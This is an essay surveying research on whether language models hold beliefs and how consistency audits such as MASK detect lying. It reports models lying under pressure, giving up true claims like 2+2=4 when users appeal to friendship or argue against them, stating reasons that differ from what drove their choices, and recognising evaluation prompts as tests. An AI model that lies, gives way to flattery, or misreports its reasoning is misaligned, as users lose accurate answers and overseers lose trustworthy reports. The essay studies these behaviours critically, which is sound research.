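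*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a list of simple statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe", and tests whether its replies follow from that list. A model with both statements should also accept that Paris is in a European country. This approach is close to the representationalist distinction between core and tacit beliefs, although the audit records only the model's replies, not the list itself.

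*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests a fact together with neighbouring facts and uses Bayes' theorem to compare the hypotheses that the model's belief is structured and that it is not. For example, the two hypotheses might start out equally likely, and a model might get each neighbouring fact right 90 per cent of the time if its belief is structured and 50 per cent of the time if not. Three correct answers would then raise the odds in favour of structure to 1.8³, or about 5.8 to 1. This calculation treats the three answers as independent. If the model learned all three from one much-copied paragraph, they provide little more evidence than a single answer.

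Answers can also agree without a shared belief behind them. In the twenty-questions experiment, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4o never contradicted itself, though it had probably not chosen a number.

### Asking three times, then applying pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* compares what a model says when it has a reason to mislead someone with what it says when it has none. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a proposition with a known truth value, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A person wrote a prompt for each one that makes the truth inconvenient, perhaps by asking for a press statement. The prompts offer no new evidence, because a model that had changed its mind would not be lying. The audit then goes as follows:

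1. The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and record its reply.
2. In neutral conditions, they ask about the same proposition three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. A second language model reads every reply and decides what it implies about the proposition. A phrase such as "some people say" does not count as an answer.
4. If the neutral answers disagree, or the model does not know, the researchers record that it has "no belief" and do not count its reply under pressure as a lie.
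5. Otherwise they take the neutral answer to be its belief, and count the reply under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that answer.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6 per cent) and Grok 2 in the largest (63 per cent). The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4 per cent of cases. When they later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the audit 83.6 per cent of the time.

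Larger models passed the consistency checks in step 4 more often, which the researchers take as support for the view that models have beliefs. Some of this improvement probably comes from larger models having learned more facts. A model that never learned the poverty rate has to guess, and its guesses may differ. Across 27 models, accuracy was closely correlated with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87). A higher pass rate therefore shows that larger models have settled answers to more questions, but it provides little evidence about the form in which they hold those answers.

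The scoring also affects the comparison between models. Examples where a model has no belief stay in the total, so a model that knows little can look honest. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1 per cent of examples, but its neutral answers were right in only 23 per cent. Larger models lied more overall. When the researchers left out the examples with no belief, this tendency weakened, and it disappeared on a stricter score that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

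When two answers conflict, MASK classifies the model as having no belief if both came from neutral questions, but as having a belief and lying about it if one came under pressure. We treat people in much the same way. But the verdict of lying depends on the assumption that the pressure changed what the model said without changing what it took to be true.

### One number behind sixteen answers

MASK sorts models into those that have a belief about a proposition and those that do not. Smolin and Wilder instead measured how much of a model's behaviour a single degree of belief could explain. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of their three fields. In three of the 16 prompts, they asked the model how likely something was, to be answered with a number, one of five numerical ranges, or words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other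 13, they asked it for a decision.

In the medical cases, one decision was whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. Four prompts told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3, 20, 10 or 5 per cent. Four more stated that missing a sick patient was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as screening a healthy one. The last four offered a bet that the patient had the disease, which would win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if right and lose one if wrong. All three groups set the same four thresholds, so someone who thinks the patient has a 15 per cent chance of disease should say no to the first two prompts in each group and yes to the last two.

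For each decision, Smolin and Wilder fitted this formula:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here z is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's degree of belief about one case, for instance that a patient has kidney disease. Nobody observes z directly, and it must be the same for all 16 outputs for the case. The decision is a, where a = 1 means that the model screens the patient or takes the bet, and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability of that decision given z. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. Each prompt has its own α, which measures how readily the model acts on that prompt, and its own β, which measures how sharply the decision depends on z.

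If β is 4 and α is 2.77, the model is equally likely to screen or not when z is one third, as it should be at odds of two to one. It screens 94 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 6 per cent of the time when z is 0.2. If β is only 0.5 and α is 0.35, the model is still equally likely to screen or not when z is about one third, but it screens 59 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 41 per cent when z is 0.2. The stronger models looked more like the first example and the weaker ones more like the second.

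The formula has to be this restrictive because a flexible enough one could encode all 16 answers in the digits of a single number. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can never make screening less likely. In a blog post, Wilder adds that strange enough beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour, so attributing beliefs is useful only if they lead to action in roughly the way they would in a rational agent.

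The researchers estimated α and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. The success rates given earlier, about 80 to 95 per cent for the most capable models, are concordance indices, which measure the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Less capable models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

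A harder test was to predict decisions of a kind that the fitting had left out. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate values for each prompt with a shared α and β and used

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold implied by the instructions, such as one third for a bet at two to one. They fitted this to two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted the third, or fitted it to two fields and predicted the other. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed highly accurate even when both the framing and the field were new. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below its level in the first test.

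This helps explain some apparent contradictions. If a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance but declines a bet at two to one, its belief (z in the formula) may have changed between prompts, or its belief may be the same but it may be poor at judging which odds to accept (an unsuitable α). Smolin and Wilder found a good deal of this poor judgement in weaker models, though their decisions still rose and fell with z. For the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined.

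A fitted z could still leave out information the model used. Suppose the model gives two patients the same probability of disease but more often screens the one who is ill. Its decisions would then reflect information missing from its stated belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposed a test for this, and Smolin and Wilder applied a version of it to the beliefs they had fitted. For highly capable models, the decisions carried little information about the truth beyond what the fitted beliefs contained. The earlier paper also points out that an agent can sincerely act on beliefs that violate the laws of probability, so testing whether an agent acts on its beliefs is separate from testing whether those beliefs are coherent.

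No model could have learned in training whether this particular patient was ill, and almost every prompt told it to reason before answering. The high scores therefore show that strong models can put together much the same opinion 16 times. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning, which used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per field, the text in the context accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Outputs that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions that followed another, but usually less well than outputs that followed the same reasoning as the decision. The weights seem to produce broadly similar opinions about a case, which the reasoning in the context then shifts.

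### Probabilities that do not add up

Smolin and Wilder asked each model about one uncertain matter at a time. Other researchers ask about several related matters and check whether the answers obey the laws of probability, a version of the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) illustrates the problem with breaking these laws using a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. If a model gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first outcome happens, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay back $1, whichever outcome happens.

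The size of such errors can depend heavily on how researchers obtain the probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items with three possible labels each, for example that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether each label was right and, separately, whether it was not right. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers calculated the probabilities from those the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next token, and by 0.122 when they asked the model to write the probabilities as numbers.

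The two measures also produced errors in opposite directions. Measured by the next token, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote numbers, it rejected both in only ten pairs and accepted both in 47. The weights and items were the same, so this difference must come from the measure. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and its pairs were off by only 0.064. But when they asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A multiple-choice question would have hidden this error, because Jev's probabilities always add up to 1 in that format.

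Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which connects more than two answers. Suppose a model reads a news source's past record and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the source is careful. It also estimates that the source's latest claim is 90 per cent likely to be true if the source is careful and 50 per cent likely if it is careless. The overall chance that the claim is true must then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds. In this example, a direct answer of 80 per cent would give a gap of 0.34.

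The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than two percentage points in each case. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, it was 0.37. All the models answered the same questions, so most of this difference comes from the models. Models that reasoned more were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, with a gap of 0.15, used 16,900.

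The size of the gap also depended on the task. On most items that stated every probability needed, the models only had to calculate, and no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest when the model had to judge a claim with several linked parts from verbal descriptions such as "most sources are careful", reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku.

Potash also put 60 of the items in three different wordings, to separate answers that merely vary from answers that disagree under every wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, and an audit with one wording could not have told them apart. After Potash corrected for the effect of wording, a gap of 0.28 remained for Gemini, while GLM's was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. (The correction uses a different kind of average, so a figure can rise.) Averaging several answers from GLM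 would remove much of its inconsistency, but Gemini seems to have judgements that are inconsistent with each other.

A model can also obey one rule of probability judgement and break another. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the rule that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 and two others never broke the rule, and the worst model broke it 10 per cent of the time. The same five models got 28 to 33 per cent of comparisons the wrong way round in a test of whether their estimates rose with the "dose" of a cause. One possible reason is that breaking the first rule is a textbook error, which the models have read about many times. The second rule is also less strict, since more of a cause does not always produce more of its effect.

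Audit results also depend on how researchers run the model. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke the rules of probability when revising their estimates after seeing new evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. Someone who thinks a model's beliefs are whatever its weights produce without these aids will judge models less consistent than someone who counts the reasoning as part of the believer.

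### Talking a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs so central that a model would keep them even if it could not answer an argument against them. They chose five candidates: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation started with the model rejecting the corresponding falsehood. The researchers then spent up to 20 turns trying to find arguments the model could not answer. They ran five separate conversations for each model and proposition.

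The researchers offered no evidence about the propositions. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust, and Gemini and DeepSeek models agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after accepting that friends should trust each other. In others, they argued that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing. Once a model conceded this, they pressed it to apply the concession to claims about the Earth or arithmetic. They also criticised how it argued.

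All 16 models eventually gave up the propositions, the October models usually within three to eight turns. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to the arguments about knowledge. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these propositions were not core beliefs for the models under the conditions they tested.

The standard was strict, since a model failed if it gave way in any one of five attempts, whether it endorsed the falsehood or only suspended judgement. The researchers do not report how often each happened. A student who reads Descartes and says she can no longer be sure of anything would also fail on arithmetic, even though she would still rely on it when shopping. The study did not test people or less central propositions with the same conversations, so it cannot show that models give up arithmetic more easily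 than people do, or as easily as they give up trivia. The improvement between October and February is also hard to measure, because the researchers used different sequences of arguments on models that resisted.

MASK would treat many of these conversations differently. If a model says 2 + 2 = 4 when nobody is pressing it but denies it to please a friend, MASK would count it as having the belief and lying. The fresh conversations support the view that something lasting survived, since the model began each one by rejecting the falsehood again. Sokol and colleagues have good evidence that a conversation can override such a belief until the conversation ends, which matters a great deal to the user at the time, regardless of what remains in the weights.

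Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced the question of whether a belief ever gives way with one of degree. They compare "Paris is in France" with "Oslo is in Norway". A model might give both equal support but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure this, they used an activation probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. For each statement P that the probe classified as true, they calculated

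γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

Here x is any other statement in the same subject that the probe did not classify as false. Pr(P | x) is the probe's reading for "Given x, P", and t is the lowest reading among statements classified as true. If the reading for P stays above t with 88 out of 100 such statements, P's stability is 0.88. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, the typical average stability was 0.88 for statements about city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical treatments.

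The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probe readings but different stability, and challenged each one three times as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. But the differences were small, typically one to three percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the margin of error included zero. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident when challenged would look as unsteady as one that became less confident.

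Stability did not rise consistently with model size, whereas MASK's pass rates did. These results need not conflict, because MASK checks whether a model answers a few questions the same way, while γ depends on a probe's outputs for thousands of artificial sentences. Dies and colleagues found that another way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but gave scores closer to 1. A score of 0.88 therefore means little by itself. Comparisons between beliefs measured the same way are more informative, and suggest that a model may hold its belief about where Canberra is more firmly than its beliefs about many drugs.

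### The reason given and the reason at work

Some audits compare what a model says or does about a proposition, while others test whether it can correctly state the priorities or rules behind its behaviour. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of imaginary drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither option was better on all four. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

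Like Smolin and Wilder, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to the models' choices. It gives each attribute a weight, multiplies the weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute, and adds up the results to predict the choice. They took the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the inferred reason. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and less reasoning. On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred reason only 61 per cent of the time.

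Some of the mismatches come from the measure itself. If safety and efficacy contribute almost equally, requiring a single "most important" attribute makes a small difference look like an error. The model and the formula disagreed 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, compared with 11 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models also did not name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named symmetry.

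To test which account was more accurate, the researchers took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the descriptions. Removing the attribute inferred by the formula changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. The formula was therefore more accurate, though the named attribute often mattered too.

Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's view that belief is a matter of outward patterns. The models acted as if they had priorities, but could only partly state them. The format may have made stating them harder, because the model had to write its choice before its reason. With little or no reasoning beforehand, it could easily have chosen first and then found a plausible explanation. More reasoning sometimes raised the match, as with GPT-5-nano on policies, where it rose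 from 55.4 to 75 per cent. For Ministral, more reasoning lowered the match on all three subjects, though that comparison used two differently trained versions of the model.

A model can also state a rule correctly without relying on it where one would expect. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true, but it is odd to assert because asserting something normally implies believing it. The models mostly recognised this, and were more willing to accept the sentence from someone who was reading part of it aloud from a worksheet. *Assertion and Belief* then asked each model what it would say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker who said the same things was probably in. The two sets of answers often did not match, whereas they would have matched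 if the models had used their own practice to understand other speakers. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling what philosophers have said about such sentences.

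## Whether consistency audits assume that the beliefs already exist

Someone could argue that consistency audits make sense only if models store propositions:

1. Researchers who run an audit treat a model's several answers as reports on one thing.
2. The answers can be reports on one thing only if it existed before the questions.
3. The only thing they could all be reports on is a belief with the proposition as its content.
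4. So consistency audits presuppose stored beliefs in propositions.

If consistency audits assume that models already store beliefs, a dispositionalist cannot consistently run one. An audit also could not be evidence that models store beliefs, because the researchers would have assumed this from the start. Some wording in the field encourages this argument. *The MASK Benchmark* describes beliefs as a model's "consistent internalization of facts", which guides its answers. But its test requires only that a model's neutral answers agree, and researchers can check that without knowing whether the model has internalised anything.

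### Other things that could make answers agree

Suppose a model says in five separate conversations that Canberra is nearer to Sydney than to Perth. It may have stored that proposition. It may instead have something like a map, with a position for each city, or a skill at estimating distances that it learned from reading about flights and drives. Any of these would make the five answers agree, so a stored proposition is only one possible explanation.

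Answers can also agree without any single cause inside the system. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of an enormous lookup table, like the program with a separate entry for each question about the Eiffel Tower. Its replies might be perfectly consistent, but only because whoever compiled the table made them so. The paper also describes a chess program that, like Dennett's, has a habit it may not represent. It often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack, but it finds each one through a new search of possible moves. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work exactly this way, but use the example to show that such patterns are possible.

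The best defence of the argument is that whatever produces the five consistent answers must carry the information that Canberra is nearer to Sydney, and so can be called a stored belief in that proposition. By that standard, though, a single map, or the record *there are eight planets*, would count as countless stored beliefs. The conclusion then holds only if "stored" no longer means that a proposition has its own record.

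There may also be no fact about which of several closely related propositions lies behind the answers, as with Cynthia's beliefs about her beer. If someone asked her five times whether there was beer in the fridge, she would say yes each time, and her answers would fit all of the propositions equally well.

### What has to be there before the question

A chemist who sees five pinches of salt dissolve in water can conclude that the salt was already soluble in the jar. A dispositionalist can similarly take five answers as evidence that a model believed Canberra was Australia's capital before anyone asked, without treating that belief as a stored proposition.

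Something in the model's weights must explain this disposition, as the structure of salt explains why it dissolves. But whatever explains the disposition need not have the same content as the belief, as Schwitzgebel says about people.

The defender has a better reply, which relies on the word "report". A thermometer reading reports a temperature and can be wrong about it, whereas dissolving salt reports nothing. If researchers treat one of the five answers as a misreport, there must be something it misreports. A dispositionalist can answer that the odd answer is wrong about Australia and out of character for the model, just as a rude remark can be out of character for a polite person without misreporting an inner statement of politeness.

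Within one conversation, a model's answers may agree because the later ones draw on what it wrote in reply to the first question. Separate conversations rule this out. If the answers still agree, either the weights favour that answer or the prompts all push the model towards it. Researchers who infer a standing belief from this agreement are therefore assuming that something in the weights had already determined the answer, but it could be a record, a map or a skill.

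### Auditing what a model asserts

Researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent without assuming that the answers report anything inside the model. Similarly, when an accountant finds two incompatible figures for the same debt, they are a problem whatever anyone at the company believed. If a travel company's chatbot tells one customer that Australia's capital is Canberra and another that it is Sydney, the company has a problem even if the chatbot is only a lookup table. In Brandom's terms, the researchers are checking whether a speaker could keep all these commitments at once.

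Even researchers who infer a belief from the answers may not assume much about its form. Smolin and Wilder fitted one number to 16 outputs but leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Similarly, a teacher could use one number for "scientific ability" to predict pupils' marks in physics, chemistry and biology, and might predict them well even if no single thing in the pupils' brains corresponded to that number.

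The defender can fairly object that an audit of assertions is not enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to say that a model lied, or to predict what it will do in a new task, has to treat its answers as signs of something else. A lasting disposition would be enough, so audits do not presuppose stored propositions. But anyone who uses an audit to attribute a standing belief does assume that the answers have a common source that outlasts each conversation. The audit can provide evidence against this assumption, since answers without such a source will often disagree.

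### Three systems that answer the same question

Three systems answer a yes-or-no question about whether Canberra is nearer to Sydney than to Perth. System A has a record of the proposition and misreports it 5 per cent of the time. System B has no such record. It has a position for each city, works out the two distances and compares them, and it also gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. System C tosses a coin. If each error is independent of the others, the results are:

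| Result | A: stored record | B: worked out from positions | C: coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers agree | 90.5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| Five answers all agree | 77% | 77% | 6% |
| Ten answers are all correct | 60% | 60% | 0.1% |

Two of A's answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The probability that ten answers are all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. An audit can quickly distinguish C from A and B, but no number of repetitions will distinguish A from B, because they give the same answers with the same probabilities.

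Strict audits will also miss some stored beliefs. If a system must give the same answer to all five of MASK's neutral questions to count as having a belief, A will fail 23 per cent of the time even though it stores the proposition.

The figures depend on the errors being independent. If A misread its record once at the start of 5 per cent of conversations and then repeated the mistake, ten answers within a conversation would always agree, and all ten would be right in 95 per cent of conversations. A system that said "yes" to 95 per cent of all questions would also look like A if the right answer was always yes. Researchers could detect such a system by including questions whose right answer is no, such as "Is Canberra nearer to Perth than to Sydney?"

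To tell A from B, they could ask about other places. If B had the wrong position for Perth, it would get many comparisons involving Perth wrong. A's mistakes would be more scattered, unless it had learned several of its records from the same bad source.

Changing something inside the systems would be more decisive. If an engineer moved Perth to the east coast in B, B's answers about Canberra would change, and so would its answers about the distance from Perth to Adelaide. Changing A's record would affect only the one comparison. Each system's answers have a common cause, so both systems meet Davies's condition for tacit knowledge of this proposition, and the engineer has to look at what else changes. A real model might resemble A for comparisons that people often write about and B for the rest. B would become more like A if it saved each result it worked out.

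### What a failed audit could mean

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. But a failed audit has several possible explanations. For example, a model might name Canberra whenever someone asks for the capital of Australia, but book a flight to Sydney whenever someone wants to visit the capital.

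A representationalist could say that the model has stored two contradictory beliefs. According to *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Mandelbaum holds that anyone who hears that dogs are made of paper comes to believe it, even if they immediately reject it as absurd, because they store the sentence and it starts to influence their thinking. They also still believe that dogs are not made of paper. If belief works this way, a model could pass an audit and still have inconsistent beliefs, because the questions may not have brought up a contradictory one it had stored. The representationalist could also say that the model has only the belief about Canberra and fails to retrieve it when booking.

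The idea of *fragmented belief* adds an account of when each belief is used. Like Lewis with his beliefs about Nassau Street, the model might have separate bodies of belief, each fairly consistent in itself, and use one to answer quiz questions and another to plan trips.

If the model is fragmented, its answers should disagree in a regular pattern. Suppose it names Canberra in 95 per cent of direct answers but chooses Sydney in 95 per cent of bookings. Two direct answers will then agree 90.5 per cent of the time, as will two bookings, but a direct answer and a booking will agree only 9.5 per cent of the time. If researchers compare equal numbers of same-kind and mixed pairs, overall agreement will be 50 per cent, the same as for a system that picks between the two cities at random. Researchers who calculate only one overall score could therefore mistake a fragmented belief for no belief.

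Schwitzgebel would say that the model is in between believing and not believing that Canberra is the capital. He thinks that calling someone's beliefs contradictory doesn't help until one explains in which respects they act on each belief, and adds nothing afterward. But the hypothesis that the model stores two separate records could add a prediction, because researchers should then be able to correct the one behind its bookings without affecting its direct answers.

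On Schwitzgebel's view, two well-designed audits of a model could also disagree without either being faulty, whereas a representationalist would suspect that one of them had made a mistake. He gives the example of his college roommate's best friend, whose last name he could easily recall at the time. Later he could only have picked it out from similar names, and eventually he forgot it completely. A multiple-choice test would have credited him with the belief for longer than an open question, but neither test would have been faulty. He makes a similar point about the dispute among psychologists over when children first know that objects continue to exist out of sight. If children acquire this knowledge gradually, equally good tests should put it at different ages.

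The bookings might also be a poor measure of what the model takes to be the capital, since it might have chosen Sydney for the cheaper flights. Researchers could check this by asking it to book a hotel in the capital as well.

### Whether models ought to be consistent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether standards of rationality apply to language models at all. They focus on *coherence norms*, which require a believer's beliefs to fit together. For example, a believer should not believe both a proposition and its negation.

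Hofweber and colleagues think the answer depends on how developers train the model. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being a head chef is not making a mistake. When a model has learned only to predict text, its internal states work properly if they help it predict that text, much of which is contradictory. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, even if it represents the world, and that coherence norms do not apply to it. But developers can then reward the model for truthful answers, which can give its internal states the aim of being true. Contradictory states cannot all achieve that aim.

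One argument that degrees of belief should be consistent relies on a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital and 0.6 that it is not. We can measure how far these are from the truth by counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then adding the squared differences. The total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever proposition is true. If both degrees of belief were 0.5, the total would be 0.5, which is closer to the truth in either case. Joyce showed that whenever degrees of belief break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth whatever the world is like.

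This argument does not require a model to store its degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues propose calculating them from the model's answers to "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the model's degree of belief in p, as(p) is the probability that its answer amounts to yes, and ds(p) is the probability that its answer amounts to no. If it says yes with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.2, and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. System B would have a degree of belief in this sense, just as System A would.

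Even if coherence norms apply, a failed audit does not clearly show that a model is irrational, because the model may have faithfully learned from inconsistent text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training new models on partly artificial text with a known amount of inconsistency. They report that in a related experiment, a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training text was, and they take this largely as a sign that the norms have an effect. It seems at least as likely that the model was only learning its text. Better evidence for the norms' effect would be a model that became more consistent than its text after its developers rewarded it for being truthful.

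Audits that use separate conversations have a further difficulty. The coherence norms in this argument apply to beliefs that one believer has at the same time, so it matters who or what the believer is.

### One believer or several

If a different believer answers in each conversation, an audit across five conversations is more like a survey of five people. Two of them could disagree about the capital of Australia without either being inconsistent.

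Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates for the believer. One is the *model*, the program with its particular weights. Another is the *physical instance*, the hardware that runs the model. But companies can process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and one processor can handle many conversations at once. The *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues through a conversation even if the company switches to another model partway. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, the characters that models adopt. The believer could be a persona in one conversation, or the same persona wherever the model adopts it.

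Chalmers denies that the model is the believer, partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that we can't predict the model's behaviour well enough by attributing beliefs and desires to it as a whole. They are interpretationists, so they look for entities whose behaviour they can predict from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the choice of believer can be a matter of degree, since instances of the same model began with similar beliefs, which changed as they reasoned.

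Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a similar reply to the problem of instability. If someone asks a model for a poem one day and plays chess with it the next, they may be dealing with two agents, only one of which wants to win at chess. Contradictions between the two conversations would then not count against either agent. Agreement would show that the two agents started out alike, as expected if they have the same weights, rather than that one agent had been steady. An audit would still help people know what to expect from the next agent.

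If the believer is the virtual instance, the claim that a belief must exist before the question also looks odd. When the question opens the conversation, the instance did not exist beforehand and so had no earlier beliefs, even if the weights contain a record of the proposition. For the instance, that record would be more like something innate. Anyone who says that a belief about Canberra existed before the question has to attribute it to the model or to a lasting persona.

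The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is a single believer even within one conversation, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one processing step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries forward much richer information from earlier steps than the transcript contains. For audits, their argument is stronger, because researchers need only enough continuity for the model to use earlier information in later answers.

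If the believer is a persona, auditors can question the same believer in separate conversations as long as the persona stays the same. But many audits use prompts that assign a role, which may change the persona that answers.

### Whether neutral questions reveal the belief

One of MASK's prompts tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and that there has been a security breach. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this scenario, it described itself snapping to attention and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction.

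Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect to receive such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts that real users had written. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt was most likely to have, it very often said that a MASK prompt came from an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it rarely said of the real prompts. (Asking these questions may have made the models suspicious, so the results do not show that they had been suspicious already.)

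Neutral questions can look like tests too. A model might give the textbook answer to a bare question about the US poverty rate but rely on something else in a conversation about a family's budget, so the neutral answer is not automatically the sincere one. The actions of people and animals often help to settle what they believe, because observers have a good idea of what they want. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot's actions are mostly more text, and that nobody is sure what it wants. Language agents that book flights or change files give researchers more evidence.

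A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it that it could stop role-playing, whereas the same message almost always made it drop the characters in MASK's prompts. The effect did not occur when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen or gave it a much less plausible identity. Gemini therefore seems to have been doing more than obeying an instruction to stay in character. Its answer "I am Gemini" in a neutral conversation is poor evidence of what it believed after being told it was Qwen.

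Follow-up questions within the same conversation avoid some of these problems. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) followed up a model's false claim with a question whose answer should depend on whether the model believed the claim. A second model then classified the answer as consistent with the belief, inconsistent with it, noncommittal or incoherent. A model that stays in character will also answer consistently, whether or not it believes the claim, so an inconsistent answer is stronger evidence against a belief than a consistent answer is for it.

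### What a lie has to contradict

MASK follows a standard definition of lying as stating something one believes to be false, with the intention that someone else accept it as true. MASK accepts that a model without beliefs could not lie in this sense, but the definition does not require the belief to have existed before the question. If a model works out in its private reasoning that a bill comes to $391 and then tells the customer it comes to $400, it is lying, even though it formed the belief only a moment earlier.

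A model that is only ready to form a belief does not yet hold it, however. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that 112 eggs will divide equally between three boxes. When researchers ask it neutrally whether 112 is divisible by 3, it adds up the digits and says no every time. An audit would record a lie. But if the chatbot never did this check while talking to the customer, it did not believe that its claim was false, and it was careless about the truth rather than lying. Consistent neutral answers show that the model could have known that its statement was false. To find out whether it did know, researchers would need evidence from the time of the statement, such as its written reasoning or an activation probe. A later confession would not be enough, because the model may have realised that the statement was false only when asked.

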